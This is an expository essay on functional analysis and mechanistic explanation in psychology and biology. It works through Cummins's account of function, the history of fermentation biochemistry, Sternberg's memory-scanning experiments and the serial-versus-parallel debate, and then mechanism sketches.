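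Jerry Fodor argued in 1968 that a psychological explanation can appeal to a little man in the head, as long as the instructions he follows eventually break down into elementary operations, which the nervous system can carry out without further instructions. In Fodor's example, the little man keeps a library, and when you want to tie your shoes, he fetches the volume on shoe-tying and carries out its instructions. Daniel Dennett set the same requirement in the 1970s. He held that a psychologist may begin with intelligent inner agents, as long as she replaces each one with a team of less intelligent agents and continues until a simple device could do each agent's job.

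In the vending machine, step 4 might at first have read "decide whether the customer has paid enough", which seems to require an understanding of payment. Comparing 170 with 130 requires no such understanding. In the binary notation that computers use, these numbers are 10101010 and 10000010, and a machine can compare them one digit at a time from the left. The first two digits are the same in both numbers. The third is 1 in 170 and 0 in 130, so 170 is greater and the comparison can stop. To compare two such digits, the machine needs only a switch that closes when the first is 1 and the second is 0.

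Dennett's demand largely turns Cummins's first measure into a requirement, but it is stricter in one respect, because every operation has to be simpler than the original capacity, not just most of them. Suppose someone splits the capacity to hold a conversation into hearing the words, thinking of a reply and saying it. Hearing the words and saying the reply are much simpler than conversation, but nearly all the difficulty remains in thinking of the reply. The demand rules out circular explanations, but it doesn't test whether an analysis is true. An analysis that ends in switches that need no intelligence may still be the wrong one for the system.

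### Malfunction and selected functions

Many philosophers think Cummins's definition is far too permissive. Someone could analyse a valley's capacity to produce wheat into evaporation, cloud formation, rainfall and growth. Relative to this analysis, the function of the clouds is to water the wheat. Ruth Millikan used a similar example against Cummins. The three measures do not obviously exclude it, since evaporation is simpler than wheat production and differs from it in kind, and the water cycle is fairly complex.

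Millikan also objected that Cummins's definition of function does not allow for malfunction, because it requires that *x* be capable of *φ*-ing. A heart that is too diseased to pump does not meet this requirement, so on his definition pumping is not its function. But doctors call such a heart defective because it is supposed to pump.

Millikan and Karen Neander instead define functions by their history. Roughly, a trait's function is what earlier instances of it did that led natural selection to favour it. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped the owners of ancestral hearts survive and reproduce. The diseased heart has the same history, so pumping is still its function even though it can't pump. Making noise is not a function of the heart, because natural selection did not favour ancestral hearts for making it. Rain clouds have no functions, because they do not descend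 from clouds that were selected for watering wheat.

Cummins had already argued in 1975 that such accounts try to explain the wrong thing. On his view, we cite the heart's function to explain circulation, not to explain why animals have hearts. He also doubted that natural selection connects what a structure does with its presence in an animal. Many protozoans, which are single-celled organisms, have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that in fresh water pumps out the excess water that seeps in. Some marine protozoans have one too, although they tend to lose water. Cummins inferred that the processes that produce the vacuole are insensitive to what it does. He argued that an organism has a vacuole because its genes specify one, and that selection can remove bad genetic plans but can't alter them, since genes change through mutation and not because of a structure's success.

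This is true of any single mutation, but it underestimates the effect of selection over many generations. Neander later pointed out that selection makes some genetic plans common, and that the next useful mutation is more likely to occur in a common plan than in a rare one. Past success therefore affects which complex structures come to exist. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* (1993) agrees with Cummins that the main aim of functional analysis is to explain what a system can do now, but argues that he misrepresented the use of functions in evolutionary explanations, and that a historical constraint on functional analysis might solve some of its problems.

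Someone who wants to know how a system works still has to start with Cummins's notion of function. As Cummins observed, a biologist has to find out what a vacuole does for an animal before explaining why having one helped the animal. The clouds example is also less of a problem than it seems, because the clouds' function is relative to an analysis of wheat production, which a hydrologist may well want.

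Malfunction is a more serious problem, because investigators learn a great deal from systems that have broken down. If the vending machine's tube of 20p coins jams, the machine will release a can but none of the 40p change due. On the flow chart, the trouble is at step 7. But to call this a fault rather than the behaviour of a machine with a different capacity, the investigator needs a standard for how the machine should behave. That standard could be the designer's plan or the behaviour of other machines of the same model. For an animal, it might be the history of selection. Cummins's definition does not supply a standard, but it allows an investigator to add one.

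### How biochemists found the steps of fermentation

In the vending machine, the kinds of operation to look for were obvious because people already know how to add and compare. Investigators of natural systems often don't have this advantage. For example, research on the system that carries out fermentation in yeast, which Bechtel and Richardson include among their examples of complex systems, was largely a search for the right kinds of operation.

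Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. In modern notation,

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

According to *Mental Mechanisms* (Bechtel, 2005), chemists first looked for the operations of fermentation among changes in elements. In 1789 Antoine Lavoisier proposed that part of the sugar gains oxygen and becomes carbon dioxide, while the rest loses oxygen and becomes alcohol. The totals balance, with six carbon, twelve hydrogen and six oxygen atoms on each side. But one can imagine any number of ways to rearrange the atoms, and chemists had no principles for deciding which could happen. In the 1830s several researchers found that fermentation seemed to require living yeast. Louis Pasteur confirmed this in 1860, and many people began to doubt that fermentation had a chemical explanation.

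In 1897 Eduard Buchner discovered by accident that yeast juice still ferments sugar when it contains no whole cells. He attributed the entire process to one enzyme, which he named zymase. He was not sure that zymase belonged with the enzymes already known, because those only split substances by adding water, and chemists could imitate their effect by very simple means.

Positing zymase explains almost nothing by Cummins's measures, because its one operation, fermenting sugar, is the capacity that needed explaining. Buchner still made an important advance in localization by showing that fermentation could occur without living cells.

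The idea that a single enzyme carried out fermentation did not last long. Bechtel (1986), in *Building Interlevel Theories*, describes how fermentation in yeast juice slowed dramatically after a few minutes. In 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young established that zymase needed a coenzyme that survives heating. They also found that adding phosphate temporarily sped up fermentation, and that the extra carbon dioxide was proportional to the phosphate added. The phosphate ended up in hexosediphosphate, a sugar with two phosphate groups attached.

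Hexosediphosphate seemed a good candidate for an intermediate, a substance that yeast forms on the way from sugar to alcohol. But when researchers added it to their preparations, it fermented very slowly. Harden and Young concluded that it was a by-product, because the standard maxim in the field was that an intermediate in fermentation must ferment as quickly as sugar does.

The maxim sounds reasonable because, if sugar turns into B and B turns into alcohol, starting from B should be at least as fast as starting from sugar. Researchers also tested whether other candidates would ferment, mostly three-carbon compounds such as methylglyoxal, which chemists had obtained by breaking sugar down with alkalis. As Bechtel points out, they had given up describing the steps as changes in elements and had only the vocabulary for the whole process left. They therefore looked for steps that were themselves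 fermentations.

Biochemists applied the maxim and wrongly excluded hexosediphosphate, which is an intermediate. It fermented slowly because preparing the yeast extract had destroyed some of the necessary enzymes. Meanwhile, Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed a complete sequence of reactions in which sugar first splits into two molecules of methylglyoxal. Living yeast cannot ferment methylglyoxal, so the proposal violated the maxim, but researchers attributed the failure to adding the substance from outside the cell. Biochemists thought highly of the scheme for about twenty years, but it was wrong because methylglyoxal is not an intermediate.

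The maxim was a heuristic, a rule that saves work by relying on assumptions. Bechtel and Richardson point out that such rules fail systematically where their assumptions are false. The maxim relied on the assumption that fermentation was a simple chain of breakdown reactions, each of which could run on its own, but fermentation is not organised that way.

The right vocabulary came from organic chemistry. Chemists found that organic compounds consist of a carbon backbone with groups of atoms attached, such as amino, hydroxyl and phosphate groups. An operation could then be described as adding, removing or transferring a whole group. Phosphorylation, for example, adds a phosphate group. These operations are larger than the movement of single atoms, but none of them is itself a fermentation.

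Gustav Embden used this vocabulary in a scheme he published in 1933. He was studying how muscle turns sugar into lactic acid, a process that shares most of its steps with fermentation in yeast. In his scheme, hexosediphosphate splits into two three-carbon molecules, each with one phosphate group. One is oxidised and the other is reduced. The oxidised one then loses its phosphate and becomes pyruvic acid, which becomes lactic acid in muscle, or alcohol and carbon dioxide in yeast. Other researchers had already found some of the key substances but had interpreted them differently, one as a side-product.

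Embden had taken phosphate seriously partly because working muscle releases phosphoric acid. Biochemists now explain most of that release differently, so an observation he had misunderstood led him to the right kind of operation. Otto Meyerhof saw that the cell uses ATP to attach phosphate groups to sugar and later recovers ATP by transferring phosphate groups back, so the early and late steps depend on each other. By the end of the 1930s, biochemists had a coherent account of the reactions and of how phosphate circulates among them. This account satisfies all three of Cummins's measures. But Neuberg and Kerb's scheme also satisfied them fairly well, because it broke fermentation into an organised sequence of operations that were simpler than fermentation and different in kind from it. The measures can identify an analysis that would explain a capacity if it were true, but evidence is needed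 to determine whether it is true.

### Operations pitched too high or too low

Bechtel thinks cognitive scientists are in much the same position as fermentation researchers were before they could describe reactions in terms of chemical groups. Psychologists who divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval take words for what people do with information and apply them to something inside a person. He makes the same complaint about models in which the mind manipulates symbols. Alan Turing based his abstract computer on human clerks, who did long calculations by following rules and writing on paper, and theorists later placed both the clerk and the paper inside the head. *Mechanisms in Cognitive Psychology* (Bechtel 2008) mentions that Herbert Simon and his children carried out the operations of Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program, by hand before Simon and Allen Newell had a working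 version.

According to Bechtel, these operations are at too high a level, and those of connectionist models, networks of simple units loosely based on neurons, are probably at too low a level. He suspects the first are too high because the operations inside a mechanism usually differ in kind from what the whole mechanism does. If minds worked by manipulating symbols internally, as people do externally, they would be a very unusual case in the history of science.

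Cummins used similar models as his best illustration of the analytical strategy, and was impressed by the prospect of getting from storing ones and zeros to solving logic problems. The disagreement is partly about which of his measures matters most. Copying a symbol according to a rule is far simpler than proving a theorem, so there is no regress of inner agents, and the children did not need to understand logic. But copying is still something people do with symbols, so it does less well on his measure of difference in kind. This is a reason to look for alternatives, but it is weaker evidence that the models are false, since a natural system could be one of the unusual cases.

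Investigators can also mistake a list of kinds for a list of operations. Bechtel notes that memory researchers have often divided memory into types, such as memory for personal episodes and memory for general facts, without saying what operations produce either. Similarly, dividing the vending machine's sales into those with change and those without draws a real distinction and might suggest where to look, but it does not explain how the machine makes either type of sale. *A Roadmap for Understanding Memory* (2019) raises a related doubt about recollection and familiarity. People can identify these two processes by introspection, and many theories use them to explain what different brain regions contribute to remembering.

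Biochemists could correct such mistakes in ways that psychologists mostly cannot. They could poison one step and see which substance built up, as Meyerhof did when he used fluoride to make hexosediphosphate accumulate in muscle extract. They could also add a suspected intermediate and see whether the later steps went ahead. The steps of a mental process change information, and for most of the history of cognitive psychology, researchers could not observe that information between the stimulus and the response. They had to infer the operations from errors and reaction times, which can rule out some proposed sequences but give little idea of what kind of operation to propose.

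## Choosing between rival splits of the same capacity

Two systems can have the same capacity but exercise it through different operations. If one vending machine adds up the coins until they reach 130 and another counts down from 130, a customer cannot tell from the cans and the change which one she has used. An analysis may therefore fully account for what a system achieves and still list operations that the system does not perform.

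### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists call two procedures weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Strong equivalence is stricter. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, refers to the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn for the distinction and defines two procedures as strongly equivalent if and only if they are weakly equivalent and, for any system that can carry out both:

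- every intermediate state that the system passes through in the first procedure has exactly one counterpart in the second, and
- whenever the first procedure takes the system from one state to another, the second takes it from the counterpart of the one to the counterpart of the other.

Buller's example comes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and prints 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. An observer proposes that for any input *n* it computes

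(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*

and correctly predicts 727 for an input of 7. The programmer then reveals that the computer finishes by adding 2*n* − *n*, not *n*. The two rules always give the same answer, but the programmer's includes a doubling and a subtraction that the observer's does not. Flanagan was inclined to accept both as genuine explanations. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about the states the computer goes through, and he is right if the question is how the computer gets its answers. Someone who only wants to know what it will print next can use either.

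By this definition the two vending machines are strongly equivalent. Throughout a sale, whenever the first machine's running total is *t*, the second's is 130 − *t*. A 50p coin, for example, takes the first from 120 to 170 and the second from 10 to −40. But the first machine adds the value of each coin while the second subtracts it, so strong equivalence guarantees the same pattern of steps but not the same operations.

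Buller points out that if there is one procedure for a capacity, there are indefinitely many. Most are padded versions of each other, like the computer's pointless doubling, but some are serious rivals. Cummins mentions a 1992 result by Paul Smolensky and colleagues about parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. For any parser written in a certain programming language, one can construct a network of simple connected units that produces the same parses. (Rival explanations of one capacity are also a problem for trained neural networks, although researchers can read every value inside them.)

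### Two ways to multiply

In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, Cummins compares two multiplying machines. One uses repeated addition. To find 7 × 12, it starts at 0 and adds 7 twelve times. The other uses partial products, the method children learn at school. It looks up 7 × 2 = 14 and 7 × 1 = 7, moves the 7 one place to the left to make 70, and adds 14 and 70 to get 84. This takes three steps if each look-up and each addition counts as one step and moving a number to the left doesn't count.

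If the second number is *n* and has *d* digits, the repeated adder takes *n* steps, while the partial-products machine takes *d* look-ups and *d* − 1 additions, for a total of 2*d* − 1 steps.

| Problem | Answer from both machines | Steps by repeated addition | Steps by partial products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 | 84 | 12 | 3 |
| 7 × 99 | 693 | 99 | 3 |
| 7 × 100 | 700 | 100 | 5 |

The machines are weakly equivalent, but they can be told apart by how long they take. The repeated adder does more than eight times as much work for 7 × 99 as for 7 × 12, while the partial-products machine does the same amount for both. Going from 7 × 99 to 7 × 100 adds only one step for the repeated adder, an increase of about 1%, but the partial-products machine goes from three steps to five because 100 has an extra digit.

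The pattern of times distinguishes the two machines, whichever is faster. If the repeated adder took 1 millisecond (ms) per step and the other machine took 40 ms, the repeated adder would be faster on all three problems, with times of 12, 99 and 100 ms against 120, 120 and 200 ms. An investigator who didn't know how long a step takes could still tell the machines apart, but she would have to assume that a step takes about the same time whenever it occurs and that she had the details of each procedure right. The details matter because a repeated adder that first swapped the numbers, so as to add the larger one seven times, would take seven steps on every problem in the table.

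Cummins calls the first machine's steady slowing the "linearity effect", since 24 × *N* takes twice as long as 12 × *N*. It is an incidental effect, a regularity that results from the way a system exercises its capacity. The machine takes longer over larger numbers only because of how it multiplies. Psychologists rarely need to discover the capacities they study, because everyone already knows that people can see depth and learn languages. They do need to specify those capacities, and they usually have to discover the incidental effects. Nobody would construct a theory just to explain the linearity effect, but when two theories account equally well for a capacity, such effects may be the only way to tell them apart. Craver's checklist includes the gating charge for much the same reason.

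Errors can serve the same purpose. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a textbook chapter, lists them among four kinds of evidence for a functional analysis, along with the relative complexity of different problems, intermediate states, and whether a person's beliefs can alter the process. If the repeated adder skips one addition, it gives 686 for 7 × 99, which is 7 too low. If the other machine's table lists 7 × 9 as 64, it gives 704 and also gets 7 × 19 and 7 × 90 wrong.

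### Sternberg's memory-scanning experiments

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), the psychologist Saul Sternberg applied this reasoning to an operation too quick for people to observe in themselves, retrieving something they have just memorised. Eight students saw lists of one to six different digits, one digit at a time for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever as quickly as possible if the digit had been on the list and another if it had not, then tried to recall the list in order. The test digit was on the list in half the trials at each list length. The students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials, so the response times mostly measure how long correct answers took.

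Average times lay almost exactly on a straight line. For a list of *s* digits,

time ≈ 397 + 38*s* ms

which gives about 435 ms for one digit and 625 ms for six. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits through a long run of trials. The cost was again 38 ms per digit, so having used a list many times did not make it quicker to search.

Sternberg took the straight line as evidence of a serial search, in which people compare the test digit with one remembered digit after another. Each comparison takes 38 ms on average. The remaining 397 ms goes to steps that do not depend on the list's length, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand. The search covers 25 to 30 digits per second, about four times as fast as people can say digits to themselves, so they are probably not silently reciting the list.

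He then compared the two kinds of answer. A correct "no" requires all *s* comparisons. If people stopped as soon as they found a match, a correct "yes" would require fewer. The match is equally likely to be first, second or in any later position, so the average number would be

(1 + 2 + … + *s*) / *s* = (*s* + 1) / 2

or 3.5 comparisons for a list of six. The "yes" times should then rise by only 19 ms per digit, half as steeply as the "no" times. In the second experiment the slopes differed by 1.6 ms, with a standard error of 3.0 ms. They differed by 9.6 ms in the first, but mainly because "yes" answers were unusually fast for one-digit lists. For longer lists the difference was again negligible. Sternberg concluded that the search is exhaustive: people go through the whole list even after they have found the digit.

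Sternberg described conditions in which continuing the search after a match would save time, even though it requires more comparisons. Suppose that each comparison takes 38 ms, and that checking for a match takes another 100 ms and interrupts the search. With six digits, someone who checked after every comparison would need an average of 3.5 × 138 = 483 ms to find a match. Someone who made all six comparisons and checked once at the end would need 6 × 38 + 100 = 328 ms.

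The explanation mentions only operations, so the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro uses it in the dispute over whether functional analyses are merely mechanism sketches (Rumana 2025, *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*).

### Could the comparisons happen all at once?

Sternberg knew that a rising line alone does not prove that comparisons happen one at a time. If people make all the comparisons simultaneously, but some take longer than others and the answer has to wait for the slowest, a longer list gives more chances of a slow comparison, so average times go up. The highest score in a roll of dice rises for the same reason, averaging 3.5 with one die, about 4.5 with two, 5.0 with three and 5.6 with six. But each extra die adds less than the one before, whereas each extra digit added about the same amount of time. Sternberg worked out an upper limit on how much times could rise if the simultaneous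 comparisons were independent, and his students' times rose more than that.

His calculation assumed that a comparison takes no longer, on average, when others run at the same time. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, points out that the calculation therefore did not rule out a vast class of limited-capacity parallel models, in which simultaneous comparisons slow each other down.

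In the simplest such model, the comparisons share a fixed supply of processing effort equally. One comparison on its own takes 38 ms. With six, each gets a sixth of the supply and takes six times as long, so they all finish at 228 ms, exactly when a serial search would. This model also undermines the inference that the search is exhaustive. Since all the comparisons finish at the same moment, "yes" and "no" times rise equally steeply even if people respond as soon as they find a match.

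Townsend thinks that models with no random variation are unrealistic, but a parallel model can match a serial one with variation too. Suppose that each comparison may finish at any moment, with a chance that depends only on its current share of the supply, and that when one finishes, the others divide up its share. The supply is always fully in use, so comparisons finish at an average rate of one every 38 ms however many are left. The average total for *s* digits is again 38*s* ms, and the whole distribution of total times is the same as in a serial search whose comparisons vary in the same random way. In this model, the slopes are equal only if people wait for every comparison to finish, so Sternberg's argument that the search is exhaustive still holds, but his argument that it is serial does not.

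Townsend concluded that a rising line is primarily evidence of limited capacity. A flat line is much better evidence for parallel processing, because a serial search could produce one only if each comparison got faster in proportion to the number of comparisons. He complained that psychologists still automatically inferred serial search from rising lines, sometimes on the grounds that it was the more parsimonious explanation. *Set size slope still does not distinguish parallel from serial search* (2017) repeats the complaint and notes that the flaw in this inference had been common knowledge for over forty years.

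Later experiments use conditions in which the two kinds of model predict different results. In one design, every item in a display is a target and the experimenter varies how many there are. A person who examines items one at a time needs only the first, so additional targets do not change the response time. A person who examines them together can answer when the fastest comparison ends, and a very fast one is more likely when there are more targets. Townsend judges that experiments of this type have mostly supported parallel processing. A speed-up is evidence against a serial search, but its absence would not establish one, because in the fixed-supply model with random variation the first comparison ends after 38 ms on average however many targets there are.

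Another design compares accuracy when five items appear together for 200 ms with accuracy when they appear one after another for 200 ms each. If people process items serially, they have only about 40 ms for each item in the first condition and should make many more mistakes than in the second. If they process them in parallel, every item gets 200 ms in both conditions. Several groups found support for parallel processing with this design or with a variant in which the successive items appear for only 40 ms each. The inference assumes that showing items one after another does not disturb a serial process.

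People may also process different materials in different ways. Townsend reports that pattern-matching experiments suggested parallel processing for simple patterns and serial processing for more complex ones. Both designs described above use items that people can see, so their results do not directly contradict Sternberg's account of memory. Even for visual search, Thornton and Gilden, in *Parallel and Serial Processes in Visual Search*, judged the results largely inconclusive because the usual methods could not make the necessary distinctions. They developed a stricter procedure.

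### Additive factors

A related question is whether two proposed operations are separate. In the nineteenth century the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders timed a task with and without an operation and took the difference as the operation's duration. This subtraction method works only if adding the operation leaves everything else unchanged. Sternberg's additive-factors method, published in 1969, does not require removing an operation. The experimenter tests every combination of two factors, each of which changes how long one operation takes.

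For example, one might vary the length of the list in the memory task and also smudge the test digit. The times below, in milliseconds, are invented to show the two possible outcomes.

| Test digit | Two-digit list | Four-digit list | Cost of two more digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 480 | 560 | 80 |
| Smudged, if this delays only recognition of the digit | 540 | 620 | 80 |
| Smudged, if this slows every comparison | 520 | 640 | 120 |

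If people recognise the test digit before beginning the comparisons, and smudging affects only recognition, then smudging adds 60 ms whatever the length of the list. The effects of smudging and list length add up, and the experimenter infers two separate stages. If smudging instead makes each comparison 20 ms slower, it adds more time when the list is longer. The two factors then interact, and on Sternberg's original method the experimenter infers that they affect the same stage.

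Inferring separate stages assumes that one stage ends before the next begins and that each factor influences only one of them. Both factors must also have a definite effect, and the experiment must be sensitive enough to detect an interaction. Townsend notes that critics questioned whether some of the many studies reporting additive effects had enough statistical power.

Interactions are harder to interpret if the operations may overlap. Suppose operation A takes 100 ms, or 150 ms when its factor slows it, and operation B takes 120 or 170 ms. Both run at once, and both must finish before the person can respond. Slowing A delays the response from 120 to 150 ms when B is fast. When B is slow, the response comes at 170 ms whether or not A is slow. The factors therefore interact, although each affects a different operation. Townsend and others extended the method to handle overlapping operations.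 If both operations must finish, the separate delays add up when the operations are serial, but the combined delay is smaller than their sum when the operations run independently in parallel. This test keeps the number of items fixed, so limited capacity no longer confounds the result.

In 2004, psychologists reported applying the extended method to memory scanning itself. Five people in Belgrade memorised two nonsense words at a time, then judged whether a test word was one of them. The experimenters slowed the comparisons by choosing remembered words that sounded like the test word, and analysed the trials where the answer was "no". One person's times fitted a serial search and another's fitted a parallel one. The other three seemed to search serially when the test word came after 0.7 seconds and in parallel when it came after 2 seconds. If the experimenters had averaged the five people's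 times, they would have found additive effects and concluded that everyone searched serially.

In a larger experiment with Sternberg's task, Grandy, Lindenberger and Werkle-Bergner (2017, *When Group Means Fail*) tested 32 young adults over eight sessions and also found differences between people. In the first session the group averages followed Sternberg's pattern, but one session's data were not reliable enough to classify individuals. By the last three sessions the data were reliable, but the averages no longer followed the pattern, and the serial exhaustive model fitted only 13 of the 32 people. Practice may have changed how some of them searched, so we cannot tell from the later sessions what each person did at first. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a single set of operations underlies a group average.

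Additive effects do not strictly imply separate stages either. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, which may itself name a different colour. *It isn't simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour* (2012), a post on the blog idiolect, cites a demonstration by Tom Stafford and Kevin Gurney that models of this task can produce additive effects without discrete stages. Many current models are also "cascaded", meaning that one operation begins passing on information before it has finished. Any model still has to account for additive effects, but they support separate stages only if there are other reasons to think that the process has stages.

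### Double dissociation

The additive-factors method and double dissociation both test what Sternberg (2003) calls separate modifiability. By this criterion, two subprocesses are distinct modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. The additive-factors method uses a single measure, total time, which reflects both subprocesses. A double dissociation uses a separate measure for each, and requires one factor that changes only the first measure and another that changes only the second (Sternberg, 1999).

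Neuropsychologists often use brain damage as the factor. H.M. could still learn new tasks but could not remember new events, which is only a single dissociation. A sceptic could reply that remembering events is harder, and so is impaired first when a general-purpose memory is weakened. A second patient who remembered events but could not learn new tasks would rule out this reply, because remembering events cannot be both harder and easier than learning tasks.

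The inference works for the partial-products machine. If its multiplication table is damaged, it gets 7 × 9 wrong but can still add 63 and 630. If its adder is damaged instead, the reverse happens. Looking up and adding are in fact separate operations, and each test involves only one of them.

But the inference can fail when a test does not isolate an operation. Two people doing Sternberg's task might both judge how familiar the test digit seems and answer "yes" if it seems familiar enough. One has a very low threshold, so she recognises nearly every digit on the list but also accepts many that were not on it. The other has a very high threshold, so he rejects nearly every digit that was not on the list but also many that were. The first person is better at accepting old digits and the second is better at rejecting new ones, even though both perform the same operation with different thresholds.

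Henson (2011) suggests a more demanding criterion: two measures should change in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. This correctly excludes the threshold example, where raising the threshold always makes one score worse and the other better. If both scores improved from one condition to a second, but one improved and the other got worse from the second to a third, a single adjustable quantity could not easily explain the pattern. The argument still assumes that each score either always improves or always gets worse as the underlying quantity increases.

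When the factor is damage, the investigator must also assume that the rest of the system works as it did before. A patient who has learned a new way of doing a task, or a machine that was rewired during repair, may show a dissociation between operations that the intact system never performed.

### Faking the timing

Cummins raises a different objection to evidence from timing. A third multiplying machine might use partial products, calculate how long repeated addition would have taken, and delay its answer to match. It would find 7 × 99 in three steps and then wait another 96, so its timing would wrongly suggest repeated addition.

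Cummins replies that such a machine could be hard to expose, but not necessarily impossible. An investigator might disable the timer without disabling the multiplier, and the answers would then come early. The timer's own calculations also take time, and with very large numbers they may fall behind the schedule they are supposed to produce. Defenders of functional analysis add that a theory that posits a hidden timer is so much more complicated than its rival that we should prefer the rival unless we have reason to suspect a timer.

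This appeal to parsimony is reasonable as long as it does not become a general preference for efficient procedures. Buller warns against that preference, citing Sternberg's result. If people really search a whole list even after finding the match, the brain does not always use the most efficient method. The hidden timer is implausible because it is an extra mechanism that contributes nothing to multiplying, not because it is inefficient. A theorist who posits one should explain why the system has it.

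It is also easier to fake slow response times than fast ones, because a machine can delay an answer but can't give one before finding it. To match the partial-products machine on 7 × 99, a repeated adder would have to perform each step 33 times as fast. On 7 × 999,999, it would have to do 999,999 additions in the time the other machine takes for eleven steps. No fixed advantage in speed would let the repeated adder keep up on every problem, although people can only attempt problems of limited size.

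When people judge whether two drawings show the same object, they take longer the further one drawing is turned. Some psychologists think that people rotate a picture-like representation in the mind, which would make the delay a side effect of the rotation. Pylyshyn argued that the delay may instead come from a capacity to estimate times, with people using what they know about real objects to estimate how long a rotation should take. One test is whether the delay is cognitively penetrable, meaning that it changes with what people believe or want. If telling people that heavy objects turn slowly made them respond more slowly to drawings of anvils, the timing would be poor evidence of how they rotate images.

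None of these replies helps against Townsend's parallel models, whose ordinary operation produces the same response times as a serial search. These models have no timer to disable, and it is far from clear whether the parallel or the serial model is simpler.

### Where evidence from behaviour runs out

Behavioural evidence can eliminate whole classes of procedure. Sternberg's response times excluded independent comparisons that do not slow each other down, at least for averages over his students, and later arguments about mimicry have not changed that. It is much harder to show that a particular procedure is the right one, because evidence that excludes one class usually leaves several others. Some rival accounts of Sternberg's task involve no search, only a judgement of how strong a memory the test digit evokes. Defenders of serial scanning answer that many of the apparently conflicting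 results come from changes to the experiment, such as showing the whole list at once, which may lead people to do something different.

Townsend notes that when reaction times are the only data, the serial class of models is sometimes mathematically more general, so that every prediction of certain parallel models is also a prediction of some serial model. Reaction times could not then support such a parallel model against all serial ones. He stresses that this is a fact about the descriptions, and that a parallel machine made of gears or neurons still works differently from a serial one. When accuracy is measured, the parallel class is often the more general one. If someone interrupts a parallel process, several items may be partly finished, whereas a standard serial process leaves at most one. Patterns of confusion between similar items may therefore help distinguish parallel from serial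 processing when reaction times cannot.

Buller argues for a stricter limit, on which timing evidence cannot help us choose between computational theories unless each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. He concludes that psychologists have to study computations and brain processes together. If a brain multiplying by repeated addition carried out "add 7" by one process on Monday and a quite different one on Tuesday, we would have no obvious reason to expect 24 additions to take twice as long as 12. But the comparison needs only a stable average duration, which different physical processes could share. Behaviour can also provide partial evidence of this stability, since step times that vary without any pattern are unlikely to form a line as straight as Sternberg's.

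Brain measurements would still provide evidence that better reaction-time experiments cannot. Henson points out that brain imaging normally provides many measures, across places or moments, where a behavioural experiment often has only one, though using them to separate mental operations assumes that separate processors in the brain imply separate processes in the mind. Some differences between procedures may also never affect the number, order or duration of the steps. If the coin-counting machines add and subtract equally fast, timing their sales will not show which one counts down.

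## Turning the operations into a mechanism sketch

Once investigators have a plausible list of operations, they can start looking for the parts, even if they have not eliminated every rival list. It helps to first write the list as a mechanism sketch, which shows the operations in order and what passes from each one to the next, and marks a gap wherever an operation or part is still unknown. The most useful sketches also state constraints, the conditions that anything filling a gap must meet.

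### A sketch of the vending machine

Suppose the engineer who opened the vending machine has so far found only the wire coil. Her sketch might look like this.

| Operation | What it passes on | Part | Constraints on the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the coin | The coin's value | Wire coil | – |
| Update the running total | The new total | Unknown | Has at least 13 stable states and returns to the first after each sale |
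| Check whether the total has reached £1.30 | A signal to release a can | Unknown | Reacts differently to £1.20 and £1.30 |
| Release a can | A signal to give change | Unknown | Lets out one can at a time |
| Give change | Coins | Unknown | Can pay any multiple of 10p up to 90p |

The figure of 13 comes from the machine's capacity. Every coin is worth a multiple of 10p, and the machine waits for another coin at any total from 0 to £1.20, which makes 13 possible totals. The machine has to keep these totals distinct for as long as the customer takes to find the next coin. The coil can't do this, because its current returns to normal once a coin has passed. A toothed wheel with 13 positions could, and so could four on-off switches, which have 16 combinations, whereas three have only eight. The constraint is the same whether the machine counts up to 130 or down from it, so the engineer can look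 for the part before choosing between those two analyses.

Biologists find constraints in similar places. *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms* (Darden, 2002) lists the phenomenon itself, the locations of the components, and the order and duration of the stages. Biologists can also use what they know about which kinds of things can perform which activities. For example, two bases in DNA form hydrogen bonds because of their shapes and weak electric charges, so a biologist who knows that an unidentified molecule bonds with a base in this way can infer something about the molecule's shape and charge.

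### Sketches, schemas and complete descriptions

A description of a mechanism is a sketch if it omits details because nobody knows them, and a schema if the writer leaves out known details so that it covers more cases. Darden's example is the formula DNA → RNA → protein. When James Watson sketched this sequence in 1952, he did not know what the RNA stage involved. By about 1970 biologists had worked out the details, and the same formula had become a schema that anyone could fill in with a particular gene to describe how a cell makes a particular protein.

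In a complete description, each stage gives rise to the next with no gaps. What counts as complete depends on the field, since every field has things it does not try to explain further. Molecular biologists generally stop at molecules and small cell structures, and leave hydrogen bonding to chemists.

A description's completeness does not settle whether it is true. A how-possibly account describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, and a how-actually account describes the one that does. Neuberg and Kerb's scheme for fermentation had no gaps between sugar and alcohol, but it was only a how-possibly account because yeast does not work that way. Watson's sketch was correct in what it described, though it left a large gap.

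### Filler terms

Words such as "encode", "process" and "inhibit", which Craver calls filler terms, can make a gap in the sketch easy to miss. Unless someone can say what changes in the hippocampus and how, "the hippocampus encodes the event" means only that something happens there that makes it possible to remember the event later. Hommel (2019), in *Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, complains that most supposed explanations in these fields either put the phenomenon into a broader category that nobody understands any better, state the conditions in which it is likely to occur, or report brain activity that accompanies it.

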